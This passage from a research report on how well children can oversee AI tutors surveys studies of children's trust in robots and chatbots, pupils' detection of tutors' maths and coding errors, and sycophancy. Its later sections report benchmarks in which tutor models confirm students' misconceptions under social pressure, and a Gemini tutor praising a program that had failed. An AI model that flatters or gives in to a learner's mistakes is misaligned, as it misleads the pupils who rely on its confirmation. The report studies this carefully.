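| 6, after one error | 57–68% | 75–96% |
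| 7, after two errors | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8, after three errors | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Children trusted Anne and Nao equally at the start, although they knew nothing about either. One error reduced their trust only a little, and more than half of the children in every group took the partner's next suggestion. After two errors, their trust fell sharply. It fell furthest when Anne had tricked them on purpose, and only 7% of those children took her suggestion in round 7. Adults recognised that a partner who boasted about tricking them meant harm, but 54% of those playing with the boastful Anne still took her suggestion in round 7.

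The older children were the most sceptical. Some of this was a general reluctance to accept suggestions. Even while the partner was still right, each extra year of age cut the odds that a child would accept a suggestion by about a quarter. But the older children also responded more to errors than adults did. After the partner's first error, the share of suggestions that players accepted fell by 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. The four- and five-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group.

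Quick distrust helped children in this game because the partner never recovered, but that does not show that a seven-year-old is a better overseer than her mother. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults lose trust more slowly because experience has taught them that people and devices are often right on one occasion and wrong on another. With a tutor that is right 99 times in 100, a child who gave up after two errors would lose a good source of help.

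The apology made a difference only among the older children, and only when it came from the robot. For six- and seven-year-olds, the odds of following an apologetic Nao were about three times the odds of following an apologetic Anne. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children expect people to apologise, so they may take Anne's apology as mere politeness, while a machine's apology surprises them and seems sincere. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from barely above one to ten times the odds. It also comes from an exploratory analysis, and each group had only 28 children before the researchers split it by age.

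If the effect is real, it is worrying for AI tutoring. Nao apologised and then gave another wrong answer, so the children who forgave it lost the next round as well. A chatbot can easily apologise whenever a pupil objects, but the apology is no evidence that its next answer will be better.

Flanagan and colleagues also asked the children what they thought of their partners. Brink and Wellman (2020) had found that children who credited a robot with a mind of its own trusted it more. Flanagan and colleagues did not find this, but they did find that children trusted Nao more if they thought it knew the answers to a lot of questions. This matters for chatbots because they will answer almost any question a child thinks of.

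The game tested what children do once they know about an error, not whether they can find one, because it pointed out the errors for them. Children also needed no knowledge to reject a bad suggestion, since either of the other two names counted as correct in the last four rounds. Of the four steps a child must take to act on a tutor's error, the game supplied the comparison and the mismatch and made clear that the partner was to blame, whereas nothing alerted Maya to an error when she wrote down 4.

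### Agreeing with a row of robots

Children sometimes go along with machines even when they can see the right answer themselves. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A person looks at a line and says which of three other lines is the same length. The task is easy, but several others answer aloud first, and on most rounds they all give the same wrong answer.

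Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 children aged seven to nine at an English primary school. Twenty-one did a line-judging task alone, and 22 did it after three small humanoid robots had answered. On the 12 rounds in which the robots were wrong, the children with robots made more errors than those who worked alone. On the six rounds in which the robots were right, there was no significant difference, so distraction alone doesn't explain the extra errors. On the 12 rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. Random slips would have matched about half the time, because there were only two wrong lines to choose from.

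The researchers also tested 60 adults. Those who sat with three people giving wrong answers made more mistakes, but those who sat with the robots did not. The researchers did not test children sitting with other children, because it is hard to get several children to lie convincingly. So the experiment can't show whether robots influence children as much as classmates do.

As the previous section described, most four-year-olds ignored even a reliable informant who contradicted what they had seen. Vollmer's older children were more easily swayed, but they faced three robots that agreed with each other, and they had to answer aloud. A child who names the wrong line aloud may still know that it is wrong. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may also have been deferring to the adult who had set up the robots. A tutor chosen by a school also has an adult's backing, so children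 may defer to it for the same reason.

### What schoolchildren report about chatbots

The 2026 report by EU Kids Online draws on a survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries, but only some countries asked about trust. In six of those that did, 12% of the children who used generative AI said one reason was that they trusted it more than other sources. The figure was 23% in Switzerland and 2% in Croatia. It was 13% for ages 9 and 10, 8% for ages 11 and 12, and 13% for ages 15 and 16, with no steady rise or fall with age. Among children in five countries who had not used AI in the past month, 13% said that it provides made-up or false information, while 45% were just not interested.

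The survey asked about reasons for using or avoiding AI, so these figures don't measure how many children trust it. A child who trusts ChatGPT as much as her textbook would not tick the box, nor would one who doubts it but likes its speed. The researchers' interviews with teenagers give better evidence of how trust changes. A 17-year-old in Austria said that ChatGPT always gives correct answers. Sam, a 14-year-old in the UK, had caught it making a mistake in maths and now double-checks. Without that experience, he said, "I probably would continue trusting it". The children's trust changed in a similar way when the game exposed their partner's errors.

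Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026), in *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, questioned 289 pupils aged 9 to 11 at an Italian primary school. They asked whether what a voice assistant says is always true. About half the pupils answered "sometimes", roughly one in six answered "yes", and roughly one in six answered "no". The rest had never thought about it. The pupils' average score for general trust in technology was 2.83 on a scale from 1 to 5.

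Later, 85 of these pupils asked ChatGPT at least two maths questions aloud. The hall was noisy and some of the answers were wrong, which surprised, amused or confused the children. They then filled in a new questionnaire, K-AI Trust, and scored 2.72 on average. This score can't be compared with the earlier one to tell whether the session made them more wary, because the questions were different. The new questionnaire was also still being developed. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to different questions are and reaches 1 when they agree perfectly, was only 0.46 at first. It rose to 0.70 after the researchers reversed the scoring of two questions and dropped three. Some of the questions concern usefulness, safety and the use of personal data, so a child can score highly without believing that every answer is right.

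Many children in both studies seemed moderately cautious, but older pupils in China seemed more trusting. For *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 middle-school students and interviewed some teenagers. The teenagers reported fairly high trust in chatbots, which they used mainly for schoolwork, and tended to overestimate how well they understood AI.

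How much children trust a chatbot also depends on who else they could ask. For *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student project at the University of Michigan, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather consult about their own health. While 98% chose a doctor over a chatbot, only 60% chose an ordinary grown-up over a chatbot. A parent who helps with fractions is more like the ordinary grown-up than the doctor, so many children might prefer to ask an AI tutor, although the study did not cover maths.

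### What children mean by "trustworthy"

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners from second grade to the end of high school built 119 chatbots. Each chatbot had four sliders with low, medium and high settings. The confidence slider changed only how sure the chatbot sounded, from "I'm not sure, but..." on low to "The answer is..." on high. The transparency slider controlled how openly the chatbot explained its reasoning and limits.

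On a scale from 1 to 3, elementary pupils set their chatbots' confidence at an average of 2.68, middle-school pupils (aged 10 to 13) at 2.62 and high-school pupils (aged 14 to 18) at 2.29. Average transparency was higher in the older groups, at 2.18, 2.28 and 2.59 respectively. The gap in confidence between middle school and high school was wider for chatbots meant for schoolwork, at 2.69 and 2.13.

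The middle-school pupils chose confident chatbots even though their sessions had covered AI errors. The software also inserted fluent wrong answers into their tests when they gave the chatbot vague instructions. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds prefer to believe a confident speaker, and many pupils more than twice that age still seem to think that a good source sounds confident.

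Some middle-school pupils built 34 chatbots for fun. Five were designed to give wrong answers, and another five produced nonsense or went off topic. One pupil who had built both a science chatbot and a deliberately false one called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

This is a sensible use of the word "trust". People trust a smoke alarm because it does its job, and a joke chatbot that reliably jokes is doing its job too. But it makes every survey that asks children whether they trust AI harder to interpret, because a child who answers yes may mean that the AI tells the truth, or only that it works as expected. Maya's tutor answered her question at once and in a friendly tone, so it was trustworthy in the second sense when it told her that A is 4.

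At least one pupil distinguished sounding sure from being right, turning confidence "way up" on a chatbot designed to be wrong and setting a homework chatbot to medium so that it would accept corrections. The age differences are tentative. Ozturk and colleagues do not attribute the gap to age alone, because the middle-school pupils attended a two-day camp and the high-school pupils took a six-week online course.

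### Why the findings seem to conflict

Flanagan and colleagues found that older children were more sceptical of a machine that made errors. But Hoehl and colleagues, cited by Ozturk and colleagues, found that older children are more likely to trust information from machines, even though they are less inclined to see machines as human. In Vollmer's experiment, children who were older than any in Flanagan's study repeated robots' obvious mistakes. These studies put children in different situations.

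| Study | Ages | Who or what else could the child rely on? | What showed the child that the machine was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yow | 3–5 | Nobody | It misnamed familiar objects |
| Baumann and colleagues | 3 and 5 | A woman who was always wrong | Nothing, as the robot was right |
| Flanagan and colleagues | 4–7 | Two other names on the screen | Feedback after each round |
| Vollmer and colleagues | 7–9 | Her own eyes | Her own eyes |
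| Murugavel and Girouard | 7–14 | A grown-up or a doctor | Nothing, as there were no answers to judge |

"Older" also means different ages in the two studies. Flanagan's older children were six and seven, while Ozturk and colleagues compared high-schoolers with younger pupils who were as old as 13. Together, the studies don't show a single trend of trust rising or falling with age.

Feedback probably explains much of this. A child can expect machines to know a lot and still stop trusting a particular machine after learning that it is wrong. Older children may do both more readily than younger ones, because they know more about what computers are good at and pay closer attention to who gets things right. If so, older children will trust a machine more than younger children do if they never find an error, and less if they find several.

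Children's trust also depends on whether they have to choose between informants. Geng and colleagues found that preschoolers went on trusting inaccurate people, but each child met only one informant, so a child who tends to believe people could keep doing so without rejecting anyone else. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, children had to choose between a voice assistant and a person, and they preferred the voice assistant.

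Differences in the task may also help explain the results. In the robot-description study, children favoured the robot described as having a mind over the one described as having a heart for facts, but not in a social situation. A question about one's own health calls for knowledge that a chatbot may lack. The children in Vollmer's study had to contradict three robots in public, which takes more courage than pressing a different button. These explanations fit the results, but a proper test would vary the feedback, the rival and the task with the same children and the same machine.

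### What naming toys cannot show about chatbots

When a robot says "I think it is a lorp", a child can judge the claim only by the robot's record. A chatbot also gives reasons, which can persuade. The rule that Maya's tutor gave her, for example, sounded like what her teacher says. In Bernard's experiments, children up to 11 took a more detailed statement as a sign of knowledge, so an explanation could win back trust that a chatbot would lose by giving a wrong answer alone. But an explanation can also contain a step that the child recognises as false. The naming experiments don't show which effect is larger.

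The robots were also wrong far more consistently than an AI tutor is. Nao made four errors in a row within about ten minutes, and the game pointed out each one, while a tutor's errors may come weeks apart. Children who react strongly to a run of known errors might not react at all to such infrequent ones.

The children also could not argue with the robots, because all the robots' lines were recorded. A pupil who doubts a chatbot can say so, and it will answer her. It may correct itself, defend the mistake or apologise for something it got right, and each reply gives her a new reason to trust or doubt it. A child who has learned to stop trusting a robot after two errors has not practised judging such replies.

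Children trust a machine less once they know it has been wrong, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to tutors. Studies have found it with on-screen robots and with voice assistants that have no body, in children of different ages and in several countries. Sam's account of ChatGPT fits it too. I would expect Maya to become more careful if her teacher told her on Thursday where the 4 came from, but her teacher doesn't know that a tutor was involved.

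## Can pupils spot a tutor's factual mistakes?

In most of the robot experiments, a buzzer signaled the errors, or the robot misnamed something every child could name. A pupil with an AI tutor has to find the errors herself. The most direct evidence on whether she can comes from two studies in which schoolchildren heard real mistakes made by a language model. Studies of adults using a chatbot and of children judging flawed texts help explain the results.

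### A robot that got its maths wrong

In 2023, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues asked 77 pupils at a primary school in Hatfield, England, to judge a talking robot's answers to maths questions (*When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*). The pupils were in Years 3 to 5 (aged roughly 7 to 11). The robot, Pepper, gave answers generated by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The model had answered 29 questions from the Year 3 curriculum and made errors on 13. Eight of those had a wrong answer and a wrong explanation, four had a right answer with a faulty explanation, and one gave only some of the possible answers. A current model would rarely fail on questions this easy, so the study is more useful as evidence about children than about tutors.

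Up to 20 pupils at a time worked through 20 questions. For each one, they wrote down their own answer, and then Pepper read out the model's. They rated Pepper's answer by choosing one of five faces, with the middle one for undecided. If that answer contained a mistake, Pepper apologised and read out a correct answer, and the lead researcher discussed the mistake with the class.

The pupils rated 72% of the wrong answers as wrong and about 77% of the right answers as right. That is a good result for children of this age, but the task was easier than overseeing a tutor at home. Half of the answers in each session were flawed, and Pepper admitted every flaw straight afterwards, so the pupils soon had reason to expect more flaws. The researchers also asked them to judge every answer, which no one asks of a child doing her homework. And the pupils had their own answers on paper to compare with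 Pepper's, whereas Maya typed in her question without trying it first, so she had no answer of her own to compare with the tutor's 4.

The pupils also sat together, and Helal and colleagues think talking with classmates and teachers may have affected the ratings. A few confident children could have raised everyone's score.

### Disagreeing with a tutor and catching its mistake

The 72% figure combines two very different situations, so the table separates the ratings by whether the pupil had solved the problem before hearing Pepper's answer. Helal and colleagues do not report sensitivity (d′), so the last column was calculated for this report from their counts.

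| | Wrong answers rated wrong (hits) | Right answers rated wrong (false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil had solved the problem | 176 of 217 (81%) | 22 of 533 (4%) | 2.6 |
| Pupil had not solved it | 156 of 243 (64%) | 108 of 248 (44%) | 0.5 |

For pupils who had solved the problem, the hit rate converts to a z value of 0.88 and the false-alarm rate to −1.74, which gives a d′ of 2.62. For pupils who had not, the z values are 0.36 and −0.16, which gives a d′ of only about 0.5. The calculation treats "undecided" as not objecting. It also counts ratings rather than children, so the same pupil can appear in both groups, and hard questions will tend to fall in the second group.

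The 64% hit rate overstates how well pupils spot mistakes, because the same pupils also often rejected right answers. Suppose the correct answer to a sum is 8, a pupil gets 7, and the robot, Pepper, says 9. The pupil rates Pepper's answer as wrong, which counts as a hit. But she disagrees because of her own mistake, not because she has found Pepper's, and she might well have rejected 8 too.

The pupils accepted 101 of the 248 right answers that they had failed to reach themselves, so they did not simply reject whatever differed from their own answer. They accepted these answers either because the explanation made sense to them or because they assumed Pepper knew better. A pupil has to accept correction to learn from a tutor, but she also has to reject the tutor's mistakes, and a d′ of 0.5 means that she can barely tell the two apart.

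A child who needs tutoring is usually in the lower row of the table, because she asks for help with problems she can't solve. If her tutor gets 3 answers in 100 wrong, then at the rates in that row she would object to about two of the wrong answers and 42 of the right ones. A parent who followed up her objections would find a real error about 4% of the time, compared with 38% for a pupil who could already solve the problems.

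She would presumably object less often to a tutor that was nearly always right, but she would then miss more of its errors. If she objected to only one right answer in twenty, with a d′ of 0.5 she would catch about 13% of the wrong ones. The pupil who could already do the problems would catch 84% at the same rate of false alarms.

Even pupils who had solved the problem often missed a bad explanation. Helal and colleagues classed some of Pepper's answers as partly correct, apparently the right answers with faulty reasoning and the one incomplete answer. Pupils who had solved the problem rated 109 of 177 such answers (62%) as correct. A child who checks a tutor by comparing final answers will be reassured when they match, and may learn the faulty method without noticing.

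School year made no significant difference. Pupils in Years 3, 4 and 5 rated 72%, 73% and 72% of the wrong answers as wrong. This is odd, because older pupils should find Year 3 questions easier. Helal and colleagues suggest that the older classes were following a different curriculum, or that the robot distracted them.

Younger children did spot errors less often than older children in a student project at the University of Michigan. In *Age Related Differences in Children’s Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard showed children aged 7 to 14 statements from pairs of adults, doctors or chatbots and asked which of the two had made an error. The result is based on 149 of a planned 288 responses. The errors were grammatical, so younger children may have missed them more often because they know less grammar.

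### Adults miss errors too

If children missed a tutor's errors mainly because they are young, adults should catch most of them. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested adults with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The researchers planted factual errors in its answers on the topics people were studying.

Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that the study's 177 participants were college students and other adult learners. They could check the chatbot against an online textbook and a search engine, and were offered a small cash bonus for reporting problems with a button under every response. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

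Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but only a large difference would explain a gap of 30 points or more.

The 15% and 72% come from different tasks, so they don't show that children are better at this than adults. The children watching Pepper had to judge every answer, while the adults had to report errors unprompted by pressing a button, and an adult who noticed an error but didn't report it counted as having missed it. Statistics is also harder for a beginner than Year 3 maths is for a child in Year 5.

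The participants' reasons for not checking would also apply to a ten-year-old. Some looked things up only when the chatbot contradicted what they already believed, which does not help someone who has no belief yet or has a wrong one. Others were new to the topic and assumed the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors. Those who had little experience with chatbots, or whose first language was not English, reported fewer. Participants who knew less about statistics at the start also had larger drops in their scores.

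Knowledge made a difference in maths as well. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners feedback on 12 maths problems and varied how much of it was wrong. Learners who had done better on a test beforehand were better at recognising inaccurate feedback.

So being a novice is enough to make someone of any age miss most of a tutor's errors, and children are novices in nearly everything they study. But a child who knows the material may oversee a tutor quite well. A ten-year-old who has mastered her times tables could be better at judging a tutor's multiplication than an adult beginner is at judging its statistics. To find out how much being young adds to the problem, researchers would have to show the same errors to children and adults who know the subject equally well.

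Tiffany Li, who led the statistics study, suggests that students wait to use chatbots until after they have first learned a concept, for example when they revise for a test. Helal and colleagues likewise recommend that pupils learn the material before they use AI on it. This would make pupils better overseers, but it would also withhold the tutor when many of them most want one.

### Missing a contradiction

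A pupil can also know enough to catch an error but not use that knowledge. Psychologists call the skill she needs comprehension monitoring, which means checking, while reading or listening, whether you understand the material and whether it makes sense.

In *Realizing that you don't understand*, Markman (1979) had elementary school children listen to short essays that contradicted themselves. Even 12-year-olds said a sizable share of the essays made sense, including some with seemingly obvious contradictions. The children noticed contradictions more often when they were stated outright than when they had to be inferred. Poor memory does not explain why they missed contradictions, because they could recall the information when asked. They could also draw the inferences and were not generally shy about questioning the experimenter.

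In follow-up studies, Markman had children repeat the two conflicting sentences, so that both were fresh in their minds, or warned them that the essay contained a problem. She concluded that to notice a contradiction, a child has to take in the information, draw inferences from it, hold the results in mind together and compare them. Children in third to sixth grade (roughly ages 8 to 12) can do all of this but don't do it spontaneously.

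Maya would need each of these operations to catch her tutor's mistake, because the tutor never says anything as plainly false as "four tenths is more than a half". She would have to work out that if A is 4, then 4/10 must equal 9/15, recall that half of 10 is 5 and half of 15 is 7½, and see that one fraction is below a half and the other above it. A ten-year-old who has learned about fractions can manage every step, but a friendly reply that ends in a number gives her no reason to start. Her task is also harder in one way than the one Markman's children faced, because the essays they heard contained both halves of the contradiction, while Maya has to supply one half from her own knowledge.

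Weak readers are at a further disadvantage when a tutor communicates in writing. According to *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*, they notice fewer inconsistencies than their classmates do, and they are less likely to reread or take other action when they haven't understood a passage. Children may miss inconsistencies because the earlier information is no longer available in working memory when they reach the conflicting sentence, according to *Children’s comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*. Long replies should make this worse. Consistent with this, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that older learners caught more errors of logic when a chatbot wrote less.

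### Twenty-three children and a tutor that missed their bugs

*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) studied a setting much closer to ordinary tutoring than a robot quiz. Twenty-three German pupils aged 9 to 13 took part in December 2025. They worked on tasks in Scratch, a programming language in which children snap blocks together on a screen. The first task was to make a cartoon cat walk in a square. Each child wore a headset and talked to a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that could see the child's screen.

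The researchers had tested the tutor and found a central factual error in about 15% of its turns, which made them wonder whether to let children use it at all. They went ahead with a limit of about 45 minutes, a teacher in the room and an introductory video explaining that the tutor could be wrong.

In the classroom, 17% of the tutor's 1,170 turns about the tasks contained a central factual error. The tutor was even worse at noticing the children's own mistakes, failing to recognise the error in 61.5% of the 603 turns where the child's program had one to discuss. (Several turns could concern the same bug, so this is not the share of bugs it missed.) When one child said that the program hadn't worked at all, the tutor replied, "Wonderful! Now we have programmed the square."

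Few of the children seem to have realised how unreliable the tutor was. Despite the video, nine of the 23 agreed afterwards that they trusted its answers to always be correct. Seven said they had noticed it talking nonsense or making mistakes, and nine said they had not. Yet all of them had heard something incorrect or imprecise, since even the best session had 2 such turns out of 31. Seventeen found the voice friendly and patient.

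The children rarely corrected the tutor, and what they said most often was "yes". Of the 1,216 things they said to it about the tasks, 54 (4.4%) were corrections, including complaints about its tone or pace, such as "I am not finished". Even if each correction had addressed a central factual error in a different turn, they would have covered only 27% of the 199 turns that contained one.

Some children may have noticed more than they told the tutor. One child remarked to another person in the room that when the tutor was told the program hadn't run properly, the tutor said that was great.

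Scratch gives a child a check that Maya's worksheet doesn't, because she can run the program and watch what the cat does. But if the cat walks the wrong way, she learns only that something is wrong. These pupils had taken just six programming lessons, so they had good reason to suspect their own work before the tutor's advice. A tutor can also overlook a bug without saying anything false, so a child who checks every sentence finds nothing to reject. In one exchange, the tutor praised a child for changing the step size and asked what happened when the program ran, but didn't mention the real mistake, which was still on the screen.

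This was a small study at one school, and the person who did most of the coding had also taught the classes. Classroom noise and children's one- or two-word answers also made the tutor's task harder, so its error rate may not apply to typed homework help. But the result was similar in an earlier study that Jacobs and colleagues cite, where ninth-graders rated a voice tutor as fairly competent although 28.6% of its feedback was incorrect.

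### Why better tutors may be harder to oversee

A child overseeing a more accurate tutor has fewer errors to correct, but also fewer chances to find out what the tutor gets wrong. Let e be the share of the tutor's answers that are wrong, and q the chance that the child recognises a wrong answer. Over n answers, she can expect to notice n × e × q errors. If 3% of answers are wrong and she recognises 30% of those, she will notice an average of 100 × 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.9 errors in a hundred answers.

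It is plausible that about 3% of chatbot replies in real use contain an error. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, examined 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up for their students and colleagues, and found incorrect content in 91 of them (10.1%). An AI model labelled most of the conversations, after the researchers had checked its labels against their own on a sample of 45. All the users were adults. A typical conversation had seven messages, three or four of them from the chatbot, so if errors were spread evenly, about 3% of replies would contain one.

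Other tutors have had much lower or much higher error rates. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team) reports five factual errors, or 0.14% of the model's drafts. The table uses a q of 30% for all three error rates. That is a guess between the 15% of errors that adults reported and the 64% that pupils rejected when they had not solved the problem.

| Tutor | Wrong answers in 100 | Errors the child notices | Chance that she notices none |
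|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM's drafts | 0.14 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Teacher-configured chatbots (rough estimate) | 3 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Gemini with Scratch | 17 | 5.1 | under 1% |

The children in Flanagan's study sharply reduced their trust in a partner after two errors they knew about. At an error rate of 3%, a child would need about 220 answers on average to notice two errors. If she asked ten questions a week, that would take more than half a school year. At LearnLM's error rate, she would need about 2,400 answers to notice one error.

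A child who noticed so few errors would think the tutor was right about 99% of the time when the true figure was 97%, so she would overtrust it only slightly. But her general impression won't help her tell which answers are wrong, and these will often be on topics she doesn't know well enough to judge.

The calculation also assumes that q stays the same as tutors improve, but it may well fall. Developers can most easily find and fix the blatant errors, which leaves the plausible ones, and a child who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. A study by Steinbach and colleagues gives some indirect support for this second reason. Learners judged feedback to be less accurate when more of it was wrong. They learned a significant amount from feedback that was always right and, surprisingly, from feedback that was always wrong, but the researchers reported no such gain when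 half of it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people who saw error after error became suspicious, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about the maths. But the lowest nonzero error rate they tested was 50%, so it is a guess that errors at 3% would get even less scrutiny. The final test also reused the questions from the first, which may have made it easier to learn from bad feedback.

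A good objection to this argument is that rarer errors also do less harm. The errors that hurt a pupil are the ones she doesn't notice. If a tutor gives n answers with an error rate of e, and she notices a share q of the errors, she misses n × e × (1 − q). At an error rate of 3% and a q of 30%, she misses 2.1 errors per hundred answers on average. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, she misses an average of one at most, even if she has stopped checking altogether. Cutting the error rate to a third can leave her with more unnoticed errors only if she used to catch over two thirds of them, which few novices do.

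Trials of AI tutoring partly support the reply. Pupils tutored by LearnLM did at least as well as those tutored by people alone. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% of the LearnLM group answered correctly, compared with 60.7% of the other group, although the difference could plausibly be zero. But human tutors screened every LearnLM message, so the trial doesn't show what happens when errors reach pupils.

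*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used Gemini in some of their maths lessons for about eight weeks, and nobody screened its messages. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The benefits of using Gemini therefore outweighed the harm from any errors it made.

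The pupils in Sierra Leone had more help than Maya. They worked in pairs, and their teachers introduced each lesson and led a class discussion at the end, so a partner or perhaps a teacher could catch a wrong explanation. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. This is consistent with knowledge protecting pupils from errors, but the research team suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills matter, and the trial did not measure how many errors anyone caught.

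A fair comparison would also include the mistakes of the people a child might ask instead. Maya's father may be wrong about fractions more often than once in a thousand answers. No More Marking, an organisation that works on school assessment, says there is no reliable data on how often teachers make basic errors in class.

So a pupil is very likely better off with a more accurate tutor, even though she becomes less useful as a check on it. How much better off depends on the kind of error that remains. A false rule can do more harm than a slip in arithmetic because it can lead to a wrong answer on every problem the pupil applies it to, rather than just one. The errors in Li's statistics chatbot concerned the topics people were practising, and the learners who encountered them got fewer than half as many problems right. Maya's tutor made one mistake, which was to teach her to subtract the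 same number from the top and bottom of a fraction. If her worksheet has nine more questions like A/10 = 9/15, she could get most of them wrong without asking the tutor anything else.

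## Can children tell when a tutor agrees or praises too easily?

Suppose Maya tries the fraction question herself before she opens the tutor. She takes 5 away from both the bottom and the top, gets 4, and asks the tutor whether 4 is right. The tutor says it is and praises her for treating the top and bottom the same way. The answer is as wrong as when the tutor came up with it alone, but Maya is now less likely to notice because the tutor has agreed with her mistake.

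A child usually catches a tutor's error when the answer conflicts with something she believes. A sycophantic tutor agrees with what she already believes, so she sees no conflict. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) warns that students may defer to an AI's feedback without realising that it depends on what they told the AI earlier. A child may then think she has a second opinion when the tutor has mostly repeated her own.

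Pupils' ratings of Pepper, the maths robot, give a rough idea of how often children would object to a sycophantic tutor's errors. Pupils who had failed to solve a problem still rejected 64% of Pepper's wrong answers, partly because their own wrong answers were different. A sycophantic tutor repeats the child's wrong answer, so there is no difference to notice. Pupils who had solved the problem rejected only 4% of Pepper's right answers, which matched their own. Maya sees a 4 on her paper and a 4 on the screen, so as far as she can tell, she is in the same position as those pupils. A fair guess is that a child like her would object to about 4% of sycophantic errors, but nobody has measured this, and a child who was unsure of her answer might object more often.

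### How often do tutors give in?

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered every question with no suggested answer, and also after a student mentioned an answer she was considering. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right when the student suggested nothing. Its accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points, to about 53%, when she mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by almost as much, to about 83%, when she mentioned the right one.

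Larger models were less easily swayed by students' suggestions, but newer models were not always better. GPT-4.1 followed the suggestions more than GPT-4o did, although it came out nearly a year later and was generally more capable. All of these models are now old, and they had to reply with a single letter, unlike a real tutor.

A real pupil can also argue when corrected. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested how tutors respond. Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, contains 360 misconceptions, 60 each in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. One AI model wrote them and another checked them.

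Each conversation has four messages. A simulated student states the misconception and gives a reason for it, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The student may start out tentative ("Maybe I'm wrong, but I think"), neutral or "pretty sure". She then applies one of three kinds of pressure:

- **Authority:** she says that her notes contain the misconception and asks whether the notes are wrong.
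- **Feelings:** she says that she is stressed, or begs the tutor not to make her feel stupid, and asks it to confirm that she is right.
- **Advanced context:** she brings up some specialised setting, such as relativity in a lesson on basic mechanics, and asks whether her statement is true there.

Each misconception appears in nine conversations, one for each combination of three levels of confidence and three kinds of pressure, which makes 3,240 conversations in all. Kasneci and Kasneci used 108 of the misconceptions to refine their scoring and based their results on the other 252. The tutors were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

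Only the tutor's final message is scored. Of the 4,529 usable final messages, 14.1% confirmed the misconception or made the correction unclear. The two models had almost the same overall rate but different weaknesses.

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

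GPT-5.2 was fairly good at resisting clever-sounding arguments but worse at resisting a plea for reassurance. Kasneci and Kasneci conclude that strong reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will resist social pressure. They add that when a model that reasons well does give in, it can defend the mistake more persuasively.

Students' confidence made little difference to how often GPT-5.2 gave in. Claude gave in most to tentative students who raised an advanced context, in 27% of cases, compared with 12% for neutral students and 14% for confident ones. It isn't clear why. If the pattern holds for real pupils, it is unfortunate, because tentative pupils would presumably be the most willing to change their minds if the tutor stood firm.

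An appeal to authority is the easiest kind of pressure to imagine a ten-year-old putting on a tutor. If the tutor corrected Maya, she could object that her teacher says to do the same thing to the top and the bottom of a fraction. Her teacher does say that, but means multiplying and dividing. If the tutor gave in, it would be endorsing Maya's misuse of a true rule, and she could then cite both her teacher and the tutor.

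The 14% rate may not apply to tutors in general, because the benchmark used synthetic conversations and tested only two models, both since replaced by newer ones. Kasneci and Kasneci themselves call the result a warning sign to look for before release. No pupils took part, so the benchmark doesn't show that anyone learned less. It also includes no conversations without pressure, and nobody scored the tutors' first replies, so we don't know how much of the agreement the pressure caused. A search found no equivalent tutoring test of the newer models.

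### What is a "yes" worth?

If a tutor gives in to even 14% of a child's mistakes, its confirmation becomes less reliable the more often she is wrong. Suppose she gets a share p of her answers right, and the tutor confirms all of those and a share s of her wrong ones. When it tells her she is right, the chance that she is right is p / (p + (1 − p)s).

| Child's own answers | Tutor gives in to 14% of mistakes | Gives in to half | Gives in to all |
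|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 right | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 6 in 10 right | 91% | 75% | 60% |
| 2 in 10 right | 64% | 33% | 20% |

The 14% column assumes a child who pushes back every time the tutor corrects her, as the simulated students did. With that tutor, a pupil who is good at fractions can mostly rely on a "yes". For a pupil who gets only two answers in ten right, more than a third of the answers the tutor confirms will be wrong. If the tutor always gives in, its "yes" carries no information, and the pupil is right exactly as often as she was without it.

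Arvin's concern about fairness follows from the same arithmetic. A strong pupil and a weak pupil can get the same friendly confirmations from the same tutor, but the weak pupil's can be wrong much more often.

### Telling kindness from giving in

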